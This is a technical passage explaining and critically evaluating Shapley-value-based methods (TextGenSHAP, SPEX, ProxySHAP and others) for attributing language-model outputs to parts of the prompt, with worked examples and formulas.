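TextGenSHAP divides a document into passages, sentences and words so that it can credit individual words without treating the document as thousands of unrelated units. The credits are *Owen values*, which extend the Shapley value to players who belong to groups. They average only over orderings in which the members of each group arrive consecutively, so while the words of one passage arrive, every other passage is entirely present or entirely absent. PartitionSHAP also computes Owen values.

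Suppose an answer needs three facts, two from one passage and one from another, and v is 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. The ordinary Shapley value of each fact is 1/3. With Owen values, the two passages share the credit equally, so the lone fact gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. The credits still add up to 1, but symmetry now holds only within a passage, and moving a fact to another passage can change its credit even if the model's answers stay the same.

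In return, the altered prompts are more natural, since they consist mostly of whole passages. The hierarchy also lets an analyst split only the passages with high credits, as MExGen does, although MExGen's credits are not Owen values.

### A tree of earlier answers

In speculative decoding, a fast procedure proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one at a time. The proposals usually come from a smaller model. TextGenSHAP instead uses the answers that the large model has already given for other coalitions. This works well because removing one word from a long document often leaves the answer unchanged.

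The software stores these answers in a tree, where answers with the same opening share a branch, so "Houston" and "Houston, Texas" split only after the first word. For each new coalition, a single decoder pass computes the next-token probabilities at every point in the tree. The software then starts at the root and follows the most probable token at each point. If the path ends at a stored answer, generation is finished. If it leaves the tree, the model generates the rest of the answer as usual, and the software adds the new answer to the tree. The shortcut does not change the answer, because the software accepts a stored token only where the model would have chosen it.

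The same pass yields log-probabilities, which TextGenSHAP stores in the tree. One run can therefore supply both the regenerated answer and a fixed-reply score for every answer found so far. An answer that first appears late has no stored probabilities for earlier coalitions. These missing values don't matter if the analyst counts whole votes, because none of the earlier coalitions produced that answer.

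TextGenSHAP also reuses states from the encoder, which accounts for most of T5's computation on a long input. In a standard T5 encoder, every token can use information from every other token, so removing one word changes all the states. Some question-answering systems instead encode each passage separately and let the decoder combine them. A passage's states then don't depend on which other passages are present, so the software can compute them once and hide the absent passages from the decoder. Hiding single words this way is only approximate, because the states of neighbouring words still contain information about the missing word.

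Together, these techniques cut the time to compute token-level credits on long inputs from hours to minutes. Credits for whole passages took only seconds. Using ten orderings instead of 100 also cuts the number of model runs to about a tenth, but makes the sampling error about three times as large.

Enouen and colleagues then reranked the retrieved passages by credit and kept the highest-ranked ones, which raised both the share of useful passages and the accuracy of the final answers. This is evidence that the passages with the most influence on a model often do contain the answer. Ranking passages this way takes a lot of computation, however, because the model has to process many combinations of them before it writes the answer that the user sees. If the model's first answer is wrong, the passages that led to it will also get high credit.

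### Savings for decoder-only models

Most current chatbots use a single decoder, with no separate encoder, to read the prompt and write the reply. Each token can use information only from the tokens before it. Software normally *caches*, or stores, the states of tokens it has processed. If an analyst removes token 10 of a 5,000-token prompt, the first nine states are still valid, but the other 4,990 depend on the missing token and need recomputing. A random coalition usually lacks one of the first few units, so almost nothing after the fixed instructions can be reused.

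Coalitions that begin with the same passages can still share computation. With ten passages, running all 1,024 coalitions separately means processing 5,120 passages. If the software stores every distinct opening, it processes only 1,023. The savings are smaller for a random sample, where fewer coalitions have long openings in common, and the model must process a question placed after the documents again for each coalition. The software could also encode each passage separately and join the stored states, as some T5 systems do. Unless the model normally works that way, the credits would then describe a different model, one that reads passages in isolation.

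The tree of earlier answers carries over without changing the model. But it speeds up only generating the reply, and with a 5,000-token prompt and a five-token answer, nearly all the computation goes into processing the prompt. It would help more with long replies that stayed close to a stored one, but replies are less likely to do so as they get longer. The hierarchy of passages, sentences and words carries over fully, since it depends only on which coalitions the analyst tries. Methods that fit a proxy that takes little compute to the model's scores also carry over fully.

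### Letting grammar choose the coalitions

An analyst can also keep the units small and restrict how they are combined. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses grammar to do this. It starts with a dependency tree, which puts the main word of a sentence at the top and connects every other word to the word it modifies. A coalition is allowed if it contains all the words above some level of the tree, any selection from that level, and nothing below it. A word's credit is the plain average of the changes it causes when it joins allowed coalitions from its own level or higher.

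In "The film was not good", a parser may put "was" at the top, "film", "not" and "good" on the second level, and "The" below "film". The credit for "not" is an average over five coalitions, compared with 16 for the ordinary Shapley value: the empty one, "was" alone, "was" with "film", "was" with "good", and "was" with both. But "was" can join only the empty coalition, so its credit is the effect of adding it to a fully masked sentence, which is the least natural input.

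SyntaxShap's published formula gives each token its own credit and uses grammar only to determine which tokens can be present together. Vitale and colleagues instead describe the method as treating a phrase such as "descending order" as a single unit.

SyntaxShap loses efficiency because it leaves out most coalitions and weights the rest equally. Amara and colleagues attribute the loss to the fact that adding words can lower a language model's probability. That cannot be the reason, because ordinary Shapley values are efficient for any value function, including those that decrease when words are added.

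SyntaxShap tests its method on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, explaining the prediction of one next token for each sentence of up to 15 tokens. To measure faithfulness, it keeps the half of each sentence with the highest credits and calculates how much the probabilities of the model's ten most likely tokens change. A smaller change means a more faithful explanation. These are the results for a set of general statements.

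| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.711 | 0.572 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.760 | 0.257 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.786 | 0.283 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.708 | 0.546 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.638 | 0.350 |

SyntaxShap had the best score on Mistral but lost to leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values on GPT-2. Results on the other two datasets were similar. Those two methods led on GPT-2 but did worse than a random ranking on Mistral, which is odd because a ranking based on measured influence should rarely do worse than chance. The baselines may have been run incorrectly on Mistral, or their removal rule may not have matched the test's. The Mistral results are therefore weak evidence that using grammar improves the credits.

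Another experiment used 22 sentences containing "not", "no" or "without" where Mistral's next token did not reflect the negation, such as "A father is not a father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation first in more than 80% of the cases, although it would be expected to get little credit. Amara and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning differs from human expectations, but the credits could also be wrong. Deleting the negation from the complete sentence and checking whether the prediction changed would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

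### Segments chosen by people

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the units. They start with words, sentences or paragraphs and can then mark any phrase as a separate segment. They also set a rule that marks each reply true or false, for example by whether it contains "no". CafGa deletes combinations of segments, requests ten replies to each altered prompt, and scores the prompt by the share of true replies. It estimates Shapley values from these scores with KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted linear regression to a sample of coalitions.

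In one example, GPT-4o-mini has to decide whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who dislikes raw meat, and it correctly answers no. When the units are sentences, the two relevant sentences receive the highest credits. A user who wants more detail then makes separate units of phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare", "signature" and "only dish". These phrases receive high credits, and the explanation's fidelity score rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

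Part of that rise may come from the size of the segments. The score reflects how quickly the answer changes as the tool deletes the highest-ranked text, measured by the percentage of words deleted. Deleting a short phrase can change the answer as much as deleting its whole sentence, but it removes far fewer words. The user also concludes that the model followed the correct reasoning, but the credits show only that both facts influenced the answer. A model could react to each fact separately without connecting them.

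Ten people used CafGa to create explanations for tasks ranging from simple questions to long articles. Four machine learning experts then compared these with explanations from MExGen and PartitionSHAP. They picked the explanations with human-chosen segments as the most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. These percentages fit a total of only 36 choices, 23 of them for the human segments. Human segments did best on questions that require several facts, where people could separate the clauses that stated them.

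The experts judged helpfulness by reading the explanations, so the result is little evidence of faithfulness. People who see the credits may also keep redrawing the segments until the explanation looks right. CafGa displays the fidelity curve to guard against this, but Boyle and colleagues admit that the check is partly circular, since both the credits and the curve come from deleting text.

### Parts of a coding prompt

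FeatureSHAP, Vitale and colleagues' technique for programming tasks, chooses segments automatically. For a written request, GPT-4.1-mini divides the text into parts such as the main task, a constraint and the expected output. The software checks that the joined parts match the original exactly, so GPT-4.1-mini cannot paraphrase. For source code, a parser separates a method's declaration from its top-level statements. FeatureSHAP compares generated programs by their wording, syntax and data flow, and compares written summaries with BERTScore.

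A prompt of 200 tokens might have eight such parts, which reduces the number of coalitions from 2²⁰⁰ to 256. In the experiments, however, Vitale and colleagues set the sampling ratio to zero and used "only the essential feature combinations". FeatureSHAP takes its sampling method from TokenSHAP, where a ratio of zero leaves only the prompts with one unit missing. The resulting scores rank the parts as leave-one-out does, so the experiments are better evidence for using larger units than for using Shapley values.

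FeatureSHAP produced an explanation within seconds, with much less computation than TokenSHAP. In a survey, 37 professionals who use language models for programming said the credits were meaningful and helped them judge the generated code. As with MExGen and CafGa, such ratings measure how people perceive an explanation. Vitale and colleagues caution that if a requirement has almost no credit, the model may have ignored it or may have met it without being told. A developer has to inspect the code to find out which.

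### When merging changes the credits

Vitale and colleagues stress that the credit of a larger part is not simply the sum of its tokens' credits. The games used in the uniqueness proof show when the two differ. Take a game whose value is 1 if t particular words are all present and 0 otherwise, and merge g of those words into one unit. Before merging, they had credits of 1/t each, or g/t together. Afterwards the game has t − g + 1 players, so the merged unit gets

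$$\frac{1}{t-g+1}$$

The two totals are equal if g is 1 or t; otherwise the merged unit gets less. For the answer that needed three facts, merging the two from the same passage reduces their joint credit from 2/3 to 1/2 and raises the third's from 1/3 to 1/2. Because every value function is a weighted sum of such games, merging can change a total only when an interaction links at least two of the merged words to something outside the group. If the model's score contains only separate effects and interactions between pairs, the merged unit's credit equals the sum of its words' separate credits.

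The direction of this change matters when an analyst divides some parts of a prompt more finely than others. If an instruction and a document are both necessary and each is kept whole, the instruction gets 1/2 of the joint credit. If the instruction is instead split into twenty words, all of them necessary, it gets 20/21. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know how each part was divided before they can compare the instruction with the document.

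Merging can also hide effects that cancel. In the voting example, a raised the probability of the answer by 0.4 and b lowered it by 0.4. As one unit, their credit is v(ab) − v(∅) = 0, so a reader might conclude that the phrase does not matter.

The merged credit is sometimes better because it avoids prompts that nobody would write, such as those containing only one of the three tokens that Mindful Modeler counts in "Palm Coast". If an analyst computes credits at both levels with the same removal rule, a large gap between the merged credit and the sum of the individual token credits shows that the tokens interact with the rest of the prompt in ways that depend on how the text was divided.

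## Estimating with few model calls: SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP

TextGenSHAP makes each model call faster, but the number of calls still grows with the length of the prompt. A 200-token prompt has 2²⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) coalitions. Evaluating one random ordering takes about 200 calls, so 100 orderings take about 20,000.

Even 20,000 calls may be too few. Each ordering gives one sample of what a token adds. If these samples have a standard deviation of σ, their average over m orderings has a standard error of σ/√m. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the whole prompt raises the log-probability of the reply by 10, so that the average credit per token is 0.05. After 100 orderings, the standard error is also 0.05. Cutting it to 0.005 would take 10,000 orderings, or two million calls.

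### Getting more from each sample

One improvement is to pair every random ordering with its reverse. Suppose v contains only the separate effects of single tokens and interactions between pairs. In any ordering, whichever token of a pair returns second receives the whole interaction. The other token receives it in the reverse ordering, so each averages half, which is its Shapley share. Two orderings then give exact Shapley values for a prompt of any length. Interactions among three tokens still cause sampling error, because the middle token receives nothing in either ordering, although its Shapley share is a third.

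KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, replaces orderings with a regression. It looks for the credits β that minimize

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i - v(S)\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

subject to the condition that they add up to v(U) − v(∅). With these weights, the solution is exactly the Shapley value. The film review shows how this works. Only "not" alone and "good" alone enter the sum, with equal weight. Credits of 0.5 and −1 would fit both perfectly, but they total −0.5 instead of the required 2. The regression spreads the missing 2.5 equally, which gives 1.75 and 0.25.

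For longer prompts, KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probability proportional to μ and solves the same problem for the sample. With 200 tokens, about one draw in six contains a single token or all tokens but one. Every draw helps estimate all the credits, whereas a call in a random ordering affects only the credits of the token just restored and the one restored next. According to *shapr* (2025), KernelSHAP always includes the empty and the full prompt in the calculation. The credits therefore add up to the correct total however small the sample is, so a correct total does not show that the individual credits are accurate.

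Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured KernelSHAP's error by repeating the estimate 250 times for one prediction of a person's income. Nearly all of the error was random variation between runs, not systematic bias. They recommend pairing each coalition with its complement, which contains the missing units. According to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), this helps because a coalition with a high value tends to have a complement with a low one, so their errors partly cancel. Covert and Lee could prove an improvement only for a modified version of KernelSHAP, and only under a condition on v. *Shapley Values* (2025) later proved it for the usual version.

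### What a single credit per word hides

Even exact Shapley values don't show how words combine. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word a single score rate both "never" and "fails" as positive, although each is negative without the other.

Suppose v is the log odds that a model calls the review positive, and only these two words can be removed. The table compares invented values for "never fails" with values for two words that each add 1 independently, such as "moving" and "funny".

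| Words present | "never", "fails" | "moving", "funny" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | −2 | 1 |
| Second only | −2 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of each word | 1 | 1 |

The credits are identical, but removing "funny" lowers the score by 1, while removing "never" lowers it by 4 and makes the review negative. The difference comes from the interaction, which is 2 + 2 + 2 − 0 = 6 for "never fails" and zero for the other pair.

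An analyst could report interactions as well as credits, but there are many interactions to check. Twenty units have 1,140 possible groups of three, and 1,000 units have about 166 million. Earlier methods computed every interaction up to a chosen size, and their usual benchmarks had at most about 20 units.

Methods that reduce the number of language model calls further use a sample of coalitions to fit a *surrogate* or *proxy*, a second model that takes little computation to run. Once the surrogate can predict v for coalitions that the language model has never processed, the analyst reads the credits and interactions from it.

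### ContextCite's sparse linear model

ContextCite uses the simplest surrogate, a weighted sum with one weight per source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw random coalitions in which each source is present with probability one half.
2. Compute the probability of the original reply for each coalition and convert it to log odds, since a weighted sum could otherwise predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.
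3. Fit the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the weights' absolute values and so sets most of them to zero.
4. Report the weights as credits.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed only 32 coalitions to attribute the answer. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 scores, but LASSO can if only a few sources matter. Here, two sentences accounted for most of the reply, and removing both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also counted the sources whose removal at least doubled or halved the probability of a statement. In news summaries and answers to questions, this number was usually small even when the context was long.

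The surrogate also relies on effects roughly adding up. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log odds are 4 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the penalty, the best-fitting weight for each sentence is 2. The surrogate therefore predicts a drop of 2 when only one sentence is missing, but the actual drop is 0.

ContextCite's weights are not Shapley values. ContextCite samples every coalition with equal probability, so without the penalty and with enough samples, its weights would be the Banzhaf values of the log odds.

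### SPEX and the search for interactions

SPEX adds interactions to the surrogate by writing v as a sum of *Fourier coefficients*, one for each set of units T:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq U}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T), \qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq U}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S)$$

Each coefficient counts with a plus sign if an even number of its units are present and with a minus sign if the number is odd. For "never fails", the coefficient is −0.5 for the empty set and for each single word, and 1.5 for the pair. Kang and colleagues derive the Shapley value from the coefficients:

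$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

This gives each word a credit of −2 × (−0.5) = 1, as in the table. The formula omits sets with an even number of units, so the largest coefficient in the example, 1.5, does not affect the credits.

A prompt of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients. SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero and that the large ones belong to small sets, usually of fewer than five units. It finds the large coefficients with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal.

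First, SPEX combines a few random masks into a structured group of coalitions. The group has 256 coalitions in the main experiments. A Fourier transform of their scores sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins and returns the sum of each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.

SPEX then flips a chosen set of units in all 256 coalitions, making present units absent and absent units present, and runs the model again. The flip reverses a coefficient's sign if the coefficient's set contains an odd number of the flipped units. After a series of flips, the pattern of signs in a bin identifies the set behind its large coefficient. The code determines which units to flip, so that SPEX can identify the set even if smaller coefficients have corrupted some of the signs. SPEX records the coefficient, subtracts it from the other bins where it occurs, and searches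 those bins again. It uses three such groups of coalitions.

The number of calls SPEX makes grows with the logarithm of the number of units. At the main setting, it uses 31,488 calls for 200 units and 43,008 for anything from 974 to 1,992 units. For a 200-token prompt, that is still more calls than 100 random orderings would take. A smaller setting with 16 coalitions per group takes 1,968 calls, but it can separate fewer coefficients.

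### How well SPEX predicts the model's output

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier with film reviews, and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with questions from two datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. DROP questions require operations such as counting and sorting the facts in a paragraph. For both question datasets, they used fixed-reply scoring and told the model to answer as briefly as possible. They replaced each missing word or sentence with an "[UNK]" token.

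They measured faithfulness on 10,000 new random coalitions per example, with

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_S(\hat v(S)-v(S))^2}{\sum_S(v(S)-\bar v)^2}$$

where v̂ is the surrogate's prediction and v̄ is the average score. A perfect surrogate reaches 1, and one that always predicts the average gets 0. The linear model in the table is a regression on uniformly drawn coalitions.

| Task and units | SPEX | Linear model | Shapley values |
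|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.23 |

SPEX had the highest score in every row, and for the longest reviews it needed only about 82 coefficients on average. Its lead over the linear model narrowed in long texts. Methods that compute all interactions did about as well on inputs short enough for them to run. For HotpotQA examples with 32 to 63 sentences, a model with all pairwise interactions scored 0.59 and SPEX scored 0.57. SPEX therefore stands out more for handling long inputs than for its accuracy on short ones. For generated answers, the evidence for SPEX at almost 1,000 units comes from DROP, where it left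 45% of the variation unexplained.

Shapley values can get negative scores like these even when the credits are exact. For "never fails", adding the exact credits to the base value predicts 0, 1, 1 and 2, while the true scores are 0, −2, −2 and 2, so R² is −0.64. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are meant to add up to the full output and are not constrained to predict masked outputs. In a long text, the scores may also be negative because almost every random coalition contains about half the words, and for these the Shapley values predict a score near the midpoint between the empty and the full prompt. If the true scores lie elsewhere, the predictions all miss by about the same amount. Sampling error in the credits adds to the prediction error.

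Attributions on HotpotQA can also be checked against human labels, which mark the sentences needed for each answer. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of the three marked sentences. In the examples where earlier interaction methods could run, SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences than they did.

### ProxySPEX and boosted trees

Tens of thousands of calls are too many for most large models. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by also assuming that interactions are *hierarchical*. If three words have a strong joint effect, some of the pairs and single words among them should have strong effects too.

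To test this, Butler and colleagues took the largest coefficients in 20 examples from each of two tasks, film reviews and image captions. For each coefficient's set of units, they checked how many of the subsets with one unit removed also had coefficients among the largest. On average, more than 80% did. The test used coefficients that SPEX had recovered, in cases where its R² exceeded 0.9, so it may have missed functions whose structure SPEX handles badly. Neither task involved generated text.

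ProxySPEX works in four steps:

1. It draws coalitions uniformly at random and scores them with the language model. For n units it uses α·n·log₂ n coalitions, with α between 2 and 8.
2. It fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors that remain.
3. It calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests.
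4. If it improves predictions on held-out data, a regression on the original scores adjusts the coefficients that remain.

For a 200-token prompt, α = 2 means about 3,100 calls and α = 8 about 12,200.

A decision tree represents an interaction as a path. The first split separates the coalitions with "never" from those without it, each branch then splits on "fails", and the four leaves hold the values 0, −2, −2 and 2. Training chooses one split at a time, according to how much each reduces the error. It therefore relies on the hierarchy, because if a word has an effect only in combination with four others, a split on that word alone doesn't reduce the error, and the trees may never capture the group. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with artificial functions made up only of five-way interactions, which the trees fitted poorly.

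On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. Fitting the trees also takes time, so the whole procedure was only about three times as fast for the reviews and five times as fast for the captions. The tests also covered 50 examples from HotpotQA, with 64 to 128 sentences each, and 50 from DROP, with 256 to 512 words each. Averaged over each dataset, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO. Removing the units it found together also changed the output more than removing those LASSO found. SPEX had too few coalitions at these budgets to beat LASSO on the removal test for either dataset.

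### ProxySHAP reads the trees directly

A tree with d levels of splits can have up to 4ᵈ Fourier coefficients, so extracting them from deep trees is slow, and discarding the small ones reduces accuracy. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which avoids extracting the coefficients by computing Shapley values and interactions directly from the leaves.

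Each leaf is a small game with a simple rule. A coalition reaches a leaf with value c if it contains all r units that the path requires and none of the ℓ units that the path excludes. For single credits, the general formula of Thies and colleagues reduces to

$$c\,\frac{(r-1)!\,\ell!}{(r+\ell)!}\ \text{ for a required unit,}\qquad -c\,\frac{r!\,(\ell-1)!}{(r+\ell)!}\ \text{ for an excluded one.}$$

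In the tree for "never fails", the leaf for both words has the value 2 and gives each word 1. The leaf for "never" without "fails" has the value −2, so it gives −1 to "never" and 1 to "fails". The leaf for "fails" without "never" gives 1 to "never" and −1 to "fails", and the leaf for neither word contributes nothing. The total is 1 for each word. Because Shapley values are linear, contributions can be added in the same way across all leaves and all trees.

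Reading the leaves was from 2 to more than 10,000 times as fast as extracting Fourier coefficients, except for some very shallow trees. It saves no model calls, so the overall speedup is much smaller with a large language model, where those calls take up most of the time.

The trees themselves may still be wrong. ProxySHAP can correct them, because linearity also allows it to split the credits into two parts:

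$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(\hat v)+\phi_i(v-\hat v)$$

ProxySHAP computes the first part exactly from the trees. The second part is the credit for whatever the trees failed to predict, which ProxySHAP estimates from the coalitions it has already scored. This correction reliably improved the credits for single units. For interactions among k units, the bound on its variance is proportional to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of coalitions, so the correction can add more noise than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly when there are fewer than 30 units or when the number of coalitions is far above nᵏ⁻¹.

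ProxySHAP was tested on 54 datasets with up to 1,776 units. Most estimates were compared with exact values, which is a stricter test than predicting the model's outputs for masked inputs. ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, but an extension of KernelSHAP sometimes did better on pairwise interactions among roughly 30 units when many model calls were allowed. ProxySPEX was run with the same default trees as ProxySHAP, without the tuning that is normally part of its procedure.

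Most of the datasets are tabular. For the larger tabular datasets, the model being explained also used boosted trees, which Thies and colleagues acknowledge may favour a surrogate of the same kind. The only text-only task was classifying film reviews of 14 units, few enough to compute all 16,384 coalitions. ProxySHAP can use scores from a generated reply as easily as any others, but these experiments do not show how accurate its estimates would be.

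### Errors that more calls do not reduce

When one of these methods produces an implausible credit, making more model calls helps if the sample was too small. An analyst can check this by repeating the estimate with new coalitions and seeing how much the credit changes.

More calls do not help if the surrogate is too simple. A linear model fitted to all four values for "never fails" explains only 18% of their variation, even though those values cover every coalition. In Butler and colleagues' experiments, LASSO's faithfulness levelled off as the number of calls grew, while ProxySPEX's continued to rise. The remedy is a more flexible surrogate or a correction like ProxySHAP's, which replaces the error of the fit with sampling error that more calls can reduce.

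Checking the fit requires coalitions that were not used for fitting. If they are drawn uniformly from all coalitions of a long prompt, nearly all contain about half of the prompt, so a high R² on them is little evidence that the fit is accurate for nearly complete or nearly empty prompts. ProxySHAP draws all coalition sizes equally often, which matches their equal weight in the Shapley value.

A precise credit can also fail to measure what we want to know. In Mohammadi's flight question, nearly empty prompts inflated the credit of "B.", and another million evaluations would only have measured that effect more exactly. The same problem applies to SPEX and ProxySPEX, since even a surrogate with an R² of 1 would be predicting how a model responds to text full of "[UNK]" tokens.

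To test whether such a result carries over to natural prompts, Kang and colleagues used a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The last sentence of the prompt says that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had to judge whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true, and it answered correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 runs. The Shapley values were negative for "pulling" and "lever" but positive for the words around them. SPEX gave many words in the last sentence negative individual effects, which is surprising because the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever. When Kang and colleagues removed that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%.

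## Crediting the prompt or the model's own earlier words: the Attribution Contract experiments

In most of the examples so far, only parts of the prompt could receive credit. Nguyen uses a short translation to show what changes when the model's own earlier words can also receive credit. The prompt asks for "The dog is black." in French, and the model replies "Le chien est noir."

### Three questions about one translation

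An analyst might ask what made "noir" likely as the next token. The prompt and the prefix "Le chien est" are both inputs to that prediction, so both may receive credit. In Nguyen's illustration, the prefix gets most of the credit, which is reasonable because a French adjective often follows these words.

Someone checking the translation would ask which prompt words account for "noir", given that the model has already written "Le chien est". To answer this, the analyst keeps that prefix in every coalition and divides credit among the prompt words alone, and "black" then gets most of it.

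The third question is which prompt words account for the whole reply. The analyst uses fixed-reply scoring, and again only prompt words can receive credit. "Dog" gains credit from this change because it accounts for "chien".

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the first two answers can differ. The units are "black" and the prefix, the rest of the prompt stays fixed, and v is the log-probability of "noir".

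| Units present | v | Probability of "noir" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −10.1 | 0.00004 |
| "black" | −6.1 | 0.002 |
| Prefix | −3.1 | 0.045 |
| Both | −0.1 | 0.90 |

The Shapley values are 3.5 for "black" and 6.5 for the prefix. With the prefix fixed, "black" is the only unit left and gets −0.1 − (−3.1) = 3. This corresponds to a rise in the probability of "noir" from under 5% to 90%, although a reader who saw only the first pair of values might conclude that the model was mostly continuing its own sentence.

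### What an attribution must specify

Nguyen argues that credits for generated text have no fixed meaning until the analyst has stated five things, abbreviated SCOPE, which together form an *Attribution Contract*.

- Score: the number that the credits divide, such as the log-probability of "noir".
- Conditioning: whatever stays at its actual value throughout and therefore receives no credit, such as the prefix.
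- Output: the token, passage or whole reply to be explained.
- Process: how the model generates text, for instance from left to right or, in a diffusion model, by refining a whole sequence in stages.
- Eligible features: the parts that may receive credit.

The eligible features can be things other than words. If a diffusion model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an analyst can ask which refinement stage determined that answer and assign credit to the stages.

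The contract also determines how to test the credits. A deletion test should remove only eligible features, leave the fixed parts unchanged, and measure the change in the same score that the credits explain. ContextCite, for example, attributes the original reply to parts of the context, so a test that regenerates the reply would measure a different quantity.

The list doesn't include the removal rule. Nguyen separates the question an attribution addresses from the method used to compute it, and the contract covers only the question. But the removal rule changed the sign of many word credits in Mohammadi's comparison, so an analyst has to state it too.

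Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for the mistake of treating credit that went to the prefix as evidence about the prompt. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and someone computes credits for the invented word over both the source document and the summary so far. The words just before it get most of the credit and the document gets little. This shows only that the preceding words were good predictors of the next one, not that the document had nothing to do with the error. To find out which part of the document contributed, the analyst has to hold the summary fixed up to the invented word and divide credit among the parts of the document. The distinction matters in practice because tracing the error to the earlier words suggests changing how the model generates text, while tracing it to the document suggests looking at a particular passage there.

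### Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value

All of Nguyen's measurements use Integrated Gradients, which is related to the Shapley value but usually gives different credits. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method. A gradient measures how fast a score changes when one of the input numbers changes slightly. For text, the input numbers are the tokens' embeddings. The method moves all of them together along a straight line from a baseline x′ to their actual values x, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

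$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A token's credit is the sum of the credits for the numbers in its embedding. For a sufficiently smooth f, the credits add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property is called *completeness* and corresponds to efficiency. In practice, the software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 evaluations regardless of input length, whereas one random ordering takes an evaluation for every token.

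The Shapley value is what a unit adds on average if every other unit is present with probability α and α is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. With a baseline of zeros, as in Nguyen's experiments, Integrated Gradients instead multiplies every word's input by α. At α = 0.5, a Shapley coalition contains about half the words, each of them intact, while Integrated Gradients gives the model every word at half strength. The model has seen neither kind of input in training.

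Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree for a linear model with a zero baseline, according to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019). In other cases they can differ widely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 for both and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one at every point on the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are 1/2 each because neither number raises the output until the other is also present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

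Sundararajan and Najmi explain how Integrated Gradients extends the Shapley value. If an analyst splits the change in each feature into small steps and treats each step as a separate player, the Shapley values approach Integrated Gradients as the steps shrink, provided the function is smooth. They also note that infinitely many methods satisfy the four Shapley axioms when features can vary continuously, so further axioms are needed to single out one method. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds that uniqueness results from economics do not carry over unchanged, because they concern costs that can only rise with demand.

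There is also some evidence that Integrated Gradients does poorly on generated text. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, joined part of an unrelated story to a passage that contained the answer to a question. In all four models they tested, Integrated Gradients gave the story more credit than the passage. The size of the difference is unclear because their measure is defined to lie between −1 and 1, but they report scores as high as 5.10 for their own method.

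### Measurements on short answers

Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, with 120 prompts from Natural Questions, a public set of factual questions. The model always picked the most probable token and wrote at most 16 tokens. The score was the *logit* of each generated token, the raw number a model computes for every token in its vocabulary before converting them all into probabilities.

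When every earlier token was eligible, the prefix (the model's own earlier words) received 29% of the total absolute credit, slightly more than the question, which received 25%. The system prompt received 10%, and the remaining 36% went to chat template tokens, such as those that mark where a message begins. Much of that 36% went to the first token, which tends to attract attention in language models although it carries no content.

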